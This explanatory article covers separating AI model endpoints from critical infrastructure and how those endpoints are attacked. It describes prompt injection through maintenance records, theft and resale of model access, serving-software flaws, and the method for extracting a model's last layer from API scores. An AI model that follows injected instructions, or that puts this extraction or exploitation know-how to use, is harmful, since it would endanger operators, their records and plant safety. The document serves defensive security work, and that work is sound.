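# Separating AI Systems from Critical Infrastructure and Protecting Model Endpoints as High-Value Assets

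## What do separation and "model endpoint" mean?

A model endpoint is the network address and interface through which software sends requests to an AI model and receives its output. Companies use endpoints for chat assistants, document search, coding tools and agents, which are systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Some utilities and manufacturers also connect models to data from pumps, turbines and production lines. An attacker who takes over the model, or the server that runs it, can try to use any of these connections to reach the systems at the other end, and a model that makes a mistake can send them a bad instruction. Separation means removing such connections or restricting what may pass through them.

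Industrial engineers have for decades divided plant networks into compartments so that a fault or an intruder in one part stays there. Since 2015, US federal agencies have also listed their high-value assets, meaning systems or data sets that get stricter protection because their loss or corruption would do serious harm. *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies by enhancing the High Value Asset* (Mulvaney, 2018), a White House budget office memorandum, required agencies to report their listed assets to the Department of Homeland Security. If an agency chose to leave a known weakness unfixed, its head had to sign a letter accepting the risk.

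In April 2024, the US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends best practices for protecting deployed AI systems, for organisations to adapt to their own uses and threats. The agencies reasoned that AI capabilities make these systems valuable targets, and that an intruder may want to repurpose a deployed system as well as steal from it.

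### The path of one request

Suppose a maintenance planner at a water utility asks an AI office assistant why one pump has failed three times this year. The application builds a prompt from the planner's question, the developer's standing instructions and any maintenance records it finds. It can therefore read the record store, and it holds a credential for the next system that receives the prompt.

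That stop is often an AI gateway, a proxy in front of one or more endpoints that checks identity, applies limits and keeps logs. Envoy AI Gateway's *Data Plane and Traffic Flow* describes how one open-source gateway handles a request. The gateway reads the request's path, its headers and the model name in its body, and picks a destination. It converts the request to the destination's format and attaches the required API key or access token. It also checks the caller's use of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, against a budget.

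A gateway of this kind handles every prompt, holds the organisation's keys to every provider and can open connections to all of them. If the first provider fails, the gateway can send the request to another company. In the developers' example, a request goes to OpenAI first and then to Amazon's Bedrock service. A utility that has approved one provider to receive its pump records needs to know which provider the gateway will try next.

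The inference server loads the model and computes the answer. It keeps in memory the prompts in progress and the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training. In vLLM's *Security*, the developers of a widely used open-source inference server list what else the program can touch:

- When a prompt contains the web address of an image, the server fetches the image. Unless the operator has listed the permitted domains, that address may point to a service inside the company's own network.
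- An operator can connect tool servers, through which the model calls other programs. None is active by default. One optional demonstration tool runs Python code that the model has written, in a container that may be able to reach the host's network.
- Where several machines share one large model, they exchange data unencrypted and accept connections without checking who is calling. The developers want those machines on a network of their own.

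The same server answers administrative commands. One address on vLLM's ordinary web interface returns text from the model, another pauses the model, and another replaces its weights. Engineers call such administrative interfaces the management plane, and a caller who only needs text has no reason to use it. vLLM's API key protects only some of these addresses, so vLLM recommends putting a proxy in front of the server that allows requests to listed addresses and blocks the rest.

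The answer returns through the gateway, which converts it to the format the application expects and counts the tokens. If the application is only a chat window, the planner reads a paragraph about pump seals and the path ends there. An agent also acts on the output, for example by opening a work order, so a sentence hidden in an old maintenance record can do damage through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

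The NSA advises operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to encrypt those logs as sensitive information. Both measures make sense, but the logs become a second store of whatever employees have pasted into the endpoint.

### Outside provider or own server

The path can end at a server the organisation runs or at a provider's server, and what each party has to protect depends on which one it is.

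With an outside provider, the utility never holds the weights and cannot inspect the server, but it still has to protect its credentials, its prompts and any tools it connects. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some features store more data, such as uploaded files, which remain until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer set. If the model calls a third party's tool server, that third party's retention policy governs the data it receives. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days as the usual limit for its API.

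Both companies offer zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no customer content from eligible services, with some exceptions. It has become harder to get for the strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models are kept for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its staff cannot read the retained text by default, but a small group of reviewers can gain access if automated safety systems flag it. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, with advance notice. An organisation that wants the best outside model should therefore expect the provider to keep its prompts for a limited time.

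Which company holds that copy depends on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor when a customer calls its Claude models directly. On Amazon Bedrock and the version Google manages in its own cloud, the cloud company is the data processor.

An organisation that hosts the model keeps its prompts at home and takes on everything else: the weights, the server, the management plane and the machines underneath. The 2024 guidance from NSA is for this case. It covers systems that someone else developed and the organisation runs on its own premises or in a private cloud, and it explicitly leaves out organisations that use AI systems deployed by others. Its recommendations include:

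- protected boundaries between the AI system and the rest of the IT environment, with firewalls that admit only listed traffic;
- hardened containers or virtual machines for the running model;
- authentication on every exposed API;
- storage of the weights in a vault, a separate and highly restricted network zone or a hardware security module, with two people needed for access;
- a means of cutting all inbound connections to the model in a major incident.

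Some of this applies more to certain models than to others. A company that runs a freely downloadable model loses little if someone copies the original weights, but it still has good reason to stop anyone from tampering with them.

### Office IT and operational technology

The planner's assistant runs in office IT, alongside email, databases and business software. The pump belongs to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other departments and agencies, also classes building automation, transport systems and electronic door control as OT.

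An office network can usually tolerate some downtime, and its defenders worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data. A plant, however, has to keep running safely, often around the clock, on equipment that stays in service for decades. CISA notes that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. Devices on these networks may accept any well-formed command, whether it comes from an intruder or from an AI agent that is mistaken about a valve.

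Engineers use the Purdue Model to sort an industrial operator's systems into levels, from field devices such as pumps at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Software Toolbox, a vendor of industrial software, traces the model to Theodore Williams, who designed it as a reference for organising information in manufacturing. It was later applied to security. An intruder who enters at the top has to work down through the levels to manipulate a physical process, so each boundary is a natural place for a security control.

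In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI in OT with partners from five other countries. The guidance lists ways operators use or might use AI at each level.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings serve as training data for predictive models |
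| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that drive machines | A lightweight pre-trained model in the controller detects local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory control systems for one process or line | A predictive model spots early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, the databases that record plant measurements | A predictive model estimates when equipment will need maintenance |
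| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents improve workflows; other tools analyse plant and office data together |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The planner's assistant, at level 4, fits this pattern. It needs the pump's history, which the historian at level 3 can send up, but its task doesn't require a connection down to the controller at level 1.

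### Zones and the connections between them

Purdue levels sort equipment by function, which is an imperfect guide to risk. A controller that runs a pump and one that shuts the pump down in an emergency may both sit on level 1, yet an attacker who gains access to the first should not also gain access to the second. IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for industrial control security, therefore adds zones. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes zones as groups of assets formed on the basis of risk, which communicate with each other through controlled connections called "conduits". ISA (2020), the part of the standard that governs this work, sets out the steps in order: define the system, partition it into zones and conduits, assess the risk of each one, and set a target security level for each.

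By the same reasoning, an inference server that reads documents from outside the company belongs in a different zone from the payroll database, because the two have different exposure even if they are in the same server room.

Between the office and the plant, designers usually insert a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer network where every connection from either side ends. Cisco's industrial design guide adds this layer to the original Purdue levels so that the two sides can share data and services. For the pump, the historian could send a copy of its records to a server in the DMZ, and the assistant could read the copy there. Remote engineers also connect through the DMZ, using a hardened machine called a jump host, which CISA says should be the only entry point for remote access. CISA (2023) notes that an intruder then has to get past several firewalls. It also reports that boundary protection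 has been the most common finding since 2015 in its reviews of network architecture across several industries, which suggests that organisations often struggle with it.

A boundary controls which machines can communicate, but it does little to stop a permitted caller from asking for too much. Least privilege and zero trust address that problem. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, so the assistant may read maintenance records but not edit them. Zero trust is a design that checks identity and context on every request and grants no trust based on network location alone. It assumes that a breach has already happened. CISA recommends adapting zero trust for plants and calls transferring office methods wholesale "neither reasonable nor feasible", because a login check that locks an operator out during an emergency is itself a hazard.

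### Segmentation, physical separation and isolation

Separation comes in three degrees. Segmentation, the mildest, divides a network into zones and allows only listed traffic between them. Much of it is done through configuration. For example, a virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one physical switch behave like several, so an engineer can add a zone without buying equipment. However, anyone who gains control of the switch's management plane can quickly undo the separation.

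Government agencies differ on how well segmentation works. CISA ranks it among the most effective controls in OT. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, is stricter. *CI Fortify*, its July 2026 advice on protecting vital systems, describes VLANs and similar administrative controls as "minimally effective" between vital and other networks, and accepts them only as a stopgap. Most of the disagreement is about what "segmentation" covers. CISA includes firewalls, one-way hardware and physically separate networks, and it also warns that VLANs can be misconfigured. ASD's position is the safer basis for deciding whether software settings alone should separate an office AI system from a pump.

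Physical separation means that two networks share no active equipment. ASD lists switches, routers, repeaters, multiplexers and computers as active equipment, and says that nobody should be able to control the plant's backup power from a less critical network. If an inference server and a plant's control software run as two virtual machines on one physical host, they are not physically separated, even with a strong firewall between them. Physically separate networks may still exchange data over a controlled link, such as a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction.

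Isolation, the furthest degree of separation, is the ability to disconnect a system from all other networks and keep it running. ASD distinguishes this from physical separation, which describes how engineers have built the infrastructure. Full physical isolation requires physical separation first, and ASD concedes that some operators cannot achieve it, including those with widely scattered sites that depend on a telephone company's lines. For such links, ASD recommends strong encryption on dedicated devices.

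Product documentation uses "isolated" more loosely. In vLLM's instructions to put servers on an "isolated network", the phrase means a dedicated segment behind a firewall. No one expects the service to keep running when it is disconnected.

A plant can have its own switches, routers and servers and still be unable to run independently because it relies on office IT services. ASD lists the usual ones as login directories, address lookup, clock synchronisation, backups and shared storage. An AI model at an outside endpoint becomes another such dependency once operators rely on it, so CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

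## How are model endpoints attacked?

Suppose the water utility's inference server accepts requests from anyone on the internet. A stranger who finds it can run prompts while the utility pays for the hardware and electricity. With a paid cloud model, the theft shows up on a bill. Researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in 2024 and modelled a worst case that would cost the victim $46,000 a day, as Clark recounts in *LLMjacking evolved* (2026).

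An attacker's other gains depend on what the utility has connected to the endpoint. A bare inference server holds no maintenance records, only the prompts passing through its memory. But if an application searches those records before it answers and doesn't check who is asking, a stranger can query them too. A gateway holds keys to the organisation's model providers, and tool servers may be able to read files or run commands. An attacker may also be able to copy the model's weights from a badly protected server, or train an imitation on a large number of the model's replies. Some attackers use prompt injection without contacting the endpoint themselves. Researchers found a flaw that allowed this, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025.

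### How many model servers are open to strangers?

*Silent Brothers*, published by SentinelLABS in January 2026, describes a 293-day scan of the internet for Ollama, free software for running downloadable models on one's own hardware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked on the scan with Censys, a company that continuously maps the public internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

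The scan recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. Of the total, 36% appeared exactly once, while about 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the sightings. Home internet addresses also tend to change, so one computer may be counted as several hosts.

Many of these machines are probably in people's homes. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include household internet providers. By another, telecom and residential networks had 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies, and 16% of hosts were unlabeled. These figures don't show how many of the servers belong to companies, or to utilities in particular, or how many give access to anything valuable.

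About 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calling. SentinelLABS considers tool-enabled servers without authentication the most severe risk in its data, since they can carry out operations as well as write text. The 48% probably overstates that risk, because with Ollama, the application that calls the model normally supplies and runs the tools. A host can therefore advertise tool calling even if nothing on the server would carry out the actions the model requests. About 5,000 capable hosts were reachable 87% of the time, which is a more useful figure for judging what thieves can rely on.

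One-day counts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 hosts in September 2025, over half in a single Amazon network. More than 70% of the hosts in that network ran 49 or more services, while no host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to record attacks. It removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. Censys then sent two harmless questions to each, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Some of the others may have timed out, so a stranger could have used at least about 1,500 servers that day.

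*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports higher success rates. In a sample of 384, 57% of requests for text and 75% of requests for a list of models succeeded without authentication. Because success rates vary this much, a count of visible servers is a poor guide to how many a thief can use.

Later counts vary even more. In September 2025, Cisco's Talos research group found 1,139 open Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reports that the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026, about 7,600 of them in the EU, and attributes part of the increase to Shodan's improved ability to recognise Ollama. In May 2026, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the data security company Cyera about a flaw in Ollama, put the number of internet-facing servers at about 300,000.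 *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the newest count, from the security company Rapid7, which found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026, with more in Germany than in China or the United States.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | All hosts found | 21,100 |
| Censys | Same day | After removing likely honeypots | About 10,600 |
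| SentinelLABS | 293 days, published January 2026 | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of one Shodan query | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Estimate of internet-facing servers | About 300,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

Each team searched in its own way, so the low November figure doesn't prove that owners have been closing their servers. The dated snapshots suggest that between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of Ollama servers are open at a time. Cyera's estimate is far outside that range and probably covers something broader.

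Repeated counts by one company are better evidence of the trend. Censys's *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) found over 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The full report put the growth at 63% in nine months, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). The number of exposed industrial control systems rose by only 4% over a longer period, from about 129,000 in 2024 to 134,000 in early 2026, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some of the AI tools Censys counted may require a password, so its figures measure how many are reachable, not how many are unprotected.

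Rapid7's November scan also found evidence of strangers loading or creating models on Ollama servers. The names of these models appear in the server's model list. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 of the 7,675 lists (54.8%) contained signs of outside access. Odd marker names, some of which included the server's own address, appeared on 3,091 servers, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare IP address. The markers appear to come from automated scripts that check which servers they can control.

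*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 honeypots, decoy servers that imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama from late October 2026. They received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, and the first malicious request came within five hours. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests sought information about the server, such as its model list or version number. Security companies, including Censys, also send requests of that kind, so the total is a poor guide to the number of thieves. Still, an operator who opens a server for just an afternoon should expect someone to find it the same day.

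### The trade in stolen access

Some attackers look for open model servers so they can resell access to them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security's honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 970 a day. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) trace the campaign to a chain of three operations. Automated scanners list open model servers. Two to eight hours later on average, other machines test which models each server offers and how good the replies are. A website called silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

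Cohen and Fogel connect the shop to the testing machines through shared infrastructure. The link to the scanners is weaker because it depends on timing, and they allow that the sellers may just read public scan results. It is also unclear how much of the shop's stock came from open servers. Ollama mostly serves downloadable models, so a reseller of commercial models presumably also needs stolen keys or an exposed gateway.

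By late January, 60% of the attack traffic at Pillar's honeypots was instead aimed at servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Cohen and Fogel attribute this traffic to a separate group that was preparing for lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised system to others on the network. An open MCP server can let an attacker reach files, databases or a command line without tricking a model. But the honeypots recorded reconnaissance and had no company's network behind them, so the group's aim is inferred from what it looked for.

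Thieves also get into endpoints that do require authentication. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a February 2025 account of the case, names four of the defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and alleges that its members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter the customers' accounts, altered what the AI services would do and resold the access. Buyers received instructions for producing forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

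These are a plaintiff's allegations, although the court granted an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. According to Microsoft, every endpoint required a key, and customers had left their keys where others could find them. The group did not need to exploit a flaw in the inference server, and its requests looked to the service like the customers' own.

Attackers can also use free computing to power further attacks. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to make the decisions in an automated hacking tool. Clark describes a pipeline in which the model identified a target's software, matched it to known vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them and searched captured files for passwords. A separate program checked whether each attempt had worked. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read them and watch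 the developer add stages over a session of about eight and a half hours. Two days later the tool returned with the additions built in.

Every target was on a private network, and one address range matched that of a commercial training lab for security testers. Clark therefore leaves open whether the developer had a legitimate purpose, but notes that using someone else's computing power without permission is illegal either way. The tool also requested three commercial models that Ollama does not offer. Clark concludes that the tool's owner had been paying for an API, or had designed the tool for one, and then switched to a server they could use for free.

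Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports similar hijacking, this time including an attempt against a real target, which Zenity's sensors blocked. In another case, on 19 March 2026, someone connected an Ollama server to an open-source kit of more than 150 security tools. These attackers brought their own tools and took only the model's output. A server is therefore worth hijacking even if nothing is connected to it, and its owner may see only a busy processor while the attack traffic comes from elsewhere.

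### How serving software fails

The simplest failure is a missing login. Ollama's local interface does not require one, which is reasonable while only one machine can reach it. Cornelißen notes that once an operator opens it to a network, anyone who connects can list, use, load, copy or create models. A stranger can therefore use the same address to query the model and reach part of the management plane. If the company trained the model on its own data, the stranger may be able to take the weights without a sophisticated attack.

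#### Unsafe deserialisation

Other failures are flaws in the code, such as unsafe deserialisation. Machines that share a large model send each other data structures as strings of bytes, which the receiver then rebuilds, or deserialises. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can contain instructions that run during the rebuilding. This is harmless when a program reads back its own files, but a server that deserialises data from the network without checking the sender will run an attacker's code.

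Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* (November 2025) traces this mistake through several inference servers. Oligo first found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM.

Meta replaced pickle with a safer format in October 2024. In May 2025, vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, and NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on incoming messages. Modular changed its format in June. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none. An organisation that used two of these products to avoid depending on one supplier could therefore have had the same vulnerability in both.

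Oligo also found thousands of openly reachable connections using ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't show how many AI systems are vulnerable, but Oligo says some connections clearly belonged to production inference servers. The flaw mainly endangers operators who leave the traffic between their model machines open to other systems. An intruder already inside the company's network may be able to exploit it even if those machines can't be reached from the internet.

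#### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. Inference servers that can fetch images from web addresses, such as vLLM, are prone to this attack. The vulnerable versions of LMDeploy, an inference server developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, did not check where those addresses pointed.

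Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes the first attack Sysdig saw on the LMDeploy flaw listed under that number in the public vulnerability catalogue. Sysdig had set up a vulnerable server as a honeypot soon after GitHub published an advisory on 21 April 2026, and an attacker arrived 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. In eight minutes and ten requests, the attacker tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials, looked for a cache and a database on the same machine, and tested an administrative command that can disconnect parts of a model cluster. No public exploit code existed at the time, but Sysdig thinks the advisory was detailed enough for someone to write an exploit from it.

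The 12-hour figure may understate how long the attacker had to prepare. LMDeploy's developers had posted the advisory on their project page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts from a later point because few people monitor individual project pages, but the attacker may have monitored this one. Either way, an operator who installs security updates once a month would have been too late.

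The attack also shows why a model server is a good place for an attacker to start exploring a network. According to Sysdig, machines that run image models often have broad permissions in the company's cloud account because they need to load models and data from storage. A successful request for the machine's credentials could therefore have given the attacker those permissions. At the utility, they might include access to the stored maintenance records, even if the model had never read them.

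#### Memory disclosure

In the Ollama flaw that Cyera disclosed in May 2026, a malformed model file makes the server read past the end of the memory it has set aside and copy what it finds there into the model it is building. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) warns that the leaked material may include API keys, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and users' conversations. Ollama's own upload function can then send the resulting model to an outside server.

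Cyera gave the flaw a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, while Red Hat classed it as "Important", one level below its highest. Much of the danger comes from the fact that the functions for building and uploading a model don't require a login. An attacker can then obtain other people's prompts even if the server stores no conversations on disk, so a policy of keeping no logs would have offered little protection.

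#### Compromised gateways

The provider keys make a gateway a more rewarding target than most inference servers. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had two serious problems in 2026. In the first, attackers tampered with the software before customers installed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that two malicious versions were on PyPI, the main public Python package store, for about 40 minutes on 24 March. They searched the machine they were installed on for API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to an address that only looked like LiteLLM's.

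The developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code before each release. When they wrote, they were still investigating with help from Google's Mandiant unit. The malicious version could reach users within forty minutes because many programs automatically download the newest version of a package. Some programs install LiteLLM because another package depends on it, so a company could have installed the malicious version without choosing to use LiteLLM. Customers who ran the official container image were not affected, because that image uses fixed versions of its components.

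The second problem was a flaw in LiteLLM itself that lets an attacker send commands to its database without logging in. Censys's July preview reports that attackers are already exploiting it and that the number of exposed LiteLLM installations rose by 97% in nine months. Exposed installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications and agents, rose by 169% over the same period, and the US government lists four Langflow vulnerabilities as under active attack. So the products with the most access to other systems are among those that operators are putting on the internet fastest.

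### Copying a model through its replies

An attacker with no access to the server's files can still learn about a model by asking it questions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues recovered the last layer of commercial models through the models' ordinary APIs.

The method depends on how a language model produces a token. At the end of its calculation, the model has a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies this by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

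z = Wh

If the vocabulary has V tokens, z contains V scores and W has V rows and d columns. V may be 100,000, while d is only a few thousand. The scores can't vary freely, because z is a linear combination of the same d columns of W for every prompt.

The attacker collects the score vectors for n different prompts, where n is larger than d, and places them side by side in a matrix Z. If H contains the corresponding hidden vectors, then Z = WH. The rank of Z, meaning the number of independent directions in which its columns vary, can't exceed d, and with varied prompts it normally equals d. So the attacker learns the model's hidden width without seeing a hidden vector. Rounding errors can raise the rank above d, so the attacker looks at the singular values of Z, which measure how much the data varies in each direction. About d of them are large, and the rest are close to zero.

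The same calculation approximates W, the last layer, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates, because WG and G⁻¹H produce exactly the same scores as W and H for any invertible d × d matrix G. The attacker learns nothing directly about the earlier layers.

Commercial endpoints returned log probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not scores for every token. But they also let customers raise or lower the scores of specific tokens, and the researchers combined the two features over many requests to reconstruct the full score vectors. For less than $20, they extracted the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that extracting the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, which made the attack harder. Withholding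 log probabilities does not stop the method, because the researchers also recovered scores from the output token alone, by adjusting token scores and watching when the output changed. To prevent this, a provider also has to restrict the adjustments.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, requires only ordinary text replies. The new model doesn't contain the original's weights, but it may reproduce much of what the original can do. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes an attack when someone does it to a provider's model against the provider's terms and hides the purpose of the requests.

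In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distillation attacks on Claude. Its statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily produce, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic says some of the traffic came through services that resell access to its models and mix these requests with those of unrelated customers. Lenhard describes a similar resale market that relies on stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. The trade in cheap access can therefore supply people who want to copy a model as well as people who want to use one.

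Google's Threat Intelligence Group also reported distillation attempts that month. In one campaign, someone sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its detailed reasoning, which is more useful for training than a short answer. Google says it recognised the attempt as it happened and reduced what the prompts could reveal.

Both reports come from the companies that own the models, and outsiders cannot check how they identified the culprits. The prompt counts also don't show how much the imitations improved. The threat is still plausible, because distillation is a standard training method and requires only an account. It matters most to organisations whose model is itself valuable. A utility with an unmodified downloadable model has more reason to worry about the records, keys and tools its endpoint can reach.

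## Which AI systems need separation, and how much?

Two organisations that run the same model on the same server software can need very different protection. If one uses the model to answer questions about opening hours and the other lets it open work orders, most of the difference in risk comes from the model's connections to other systems. An operator therefore has to classify each AI system together with its connections, and reclassify it whenever someone adds a connection.

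### Five questions

Five questions settle most cases:

1. What can the system read? Count everything its credentials open, whether or not the task needs it, along with the prompts and logs it handles.
2. What can it change? Include changes that people make on its advice without checking.
3. Who can put text or data into it? A supplier whose manual ends up in the document store counts, and so does anyone who can alter a sensor reading.
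4. What fails if the system is wrong, and what fails if it is absent?
5. How fast can someone reverse the harm?

The safest way to assess what the system can read and change is to assume an attacker wrote all of the model's output. Prompt injection can give an attacker that control whenever outside text reaches the model, and under this assumption the operator doesn't have to guess how often an injection succeeds. The operator needs to consider mistakes separately because they can happen without an attacker, as when a model that reads only trusted sensor data recommends the wrong valve.

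A model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can reach while running, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft compares two search services. One sends fixed queries to a database, so its owner can tightly control what comes back. The other searches by meaning, which makes it harder to control what the service shares. An operator following this rule would keep payroll files out of an assistant's index, because instructing the model not to mention them is weak protection.

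How quickly an error can be reversed matters only relative to how quickly it does harm. A wrong work order may sit in a queue for a day, which gives a supervisor time to cancel it, but nobody can recall a leaked customer file. If the harm becomes permanent before someone is likely to notice and correct it, logs and alerts won't help much, and the operator has to block the path to that harm in advance.

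The answers determine the minimum separation each system needs. A system that reads only public information and changes nothing can sit in its own network segment with no route into the internal network, mainly to protect everything else from the server. One that reads internal records needs a segment that allows only listed traffic, and a read-only account. If it can also edit business records, it needs limits on each kind of edit and a way to restore the old version. A system that can affect equipment, or that holds a credential for something that can, should have no path to the plant that a software setting alone could open. That usually means physical separation, with data leaving the plant over a one-way link. If the service would stop without the AI, the operator needs a working fallback first.

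### When is an endpoint a high-value asset?

The US federal programme for high-value assets has written criteria, which other organisations can borrow. Under the 2018 memorandum by Mulvaney, an agency may designate information or a system that falls into at least one of three categories:

- **Informational value:** the information, or a system that processes, stores or transmits it, is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
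- **Mission essential:** the agency cannot perform its primary essential functions on time without it.
- **Federal civilian enterprise essential:** it serves a critical function in keeping the civilian government's systems secure and resilient.

Agencies make most of these designations, but the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security can also designate assets. Different rules apply to national security systems. The CIO Council, the forum of federal chief information officers, presents the 2018 memorandum as the programme's policy on its website.

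None of the categories mentions AI, so an endpoint qualifies based on what it handles and who depends on it. For example, a chatbot on an agency's public website might run a freely downloadable model and search only published pages. A thief would gain nothing by stealing either, and visitors could read the pages themselves if the chatbot went down. Designating it a high-value asset would bring assessments and remediation plans for very little benefit. It would also make the list less useful, since agencies have to rank their high-value assets to direct money to the most important ones. The chatbot could still harm someone with a false answer, which is a reason to test its answers, but separation would not improve them.

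An endpoint that holds credentials for a core system is a much stronger candidate. Suppose a gateway can query an agency's benefits database. The informational category covers systems that process or transmit valuable data, so the gateway can qualify even if it stores none. Whoever controls the gateway can read whatever its account can read, and an agency that had designated the database would struggle to justify leaving the gateway off the list. Often the gateway matters only because someone gave its account too much access. In that case, the easiest remedy is to narrow the access until the gateway no longer warrants designation.

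The mission-essential category is harder to meet at first. An agency that adds a model to speed up claims can still go back to processing them by hand. A few years later, it may have fewer clerks and the same deadlines, which would make the endpoint essential even though no one decided it should be. The classification therefore needs a review date.

Designation also affects procurement, because Mulvaney requires agencies to write the assessments into contracts, including those for cloud services and for systems that contractors own and run. An agency that wants to treat a commercial endpoint as a high-value asset should negotiate the assessments before signing.

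### Security levels for a zone that contains AI

High-value status is a yes-or-no label. IEC 62443, the industrial standards family that defines zones and conduits, has a finer scale, which it bases on the attacker that a zone has to withstand. Part 3-3 of the standard links each level to technical requirements, and those for network separation build on one another:

| Security level | Attacker | What the control system must be able to do |
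|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | Separate its networks logically from others |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills | Separate them physically, and block all traffic that is not listed |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control | Run its own network services, and cut all traffic across its boundary |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources and strong motivation | Cut critical networks off from the rest, both logically and physically |

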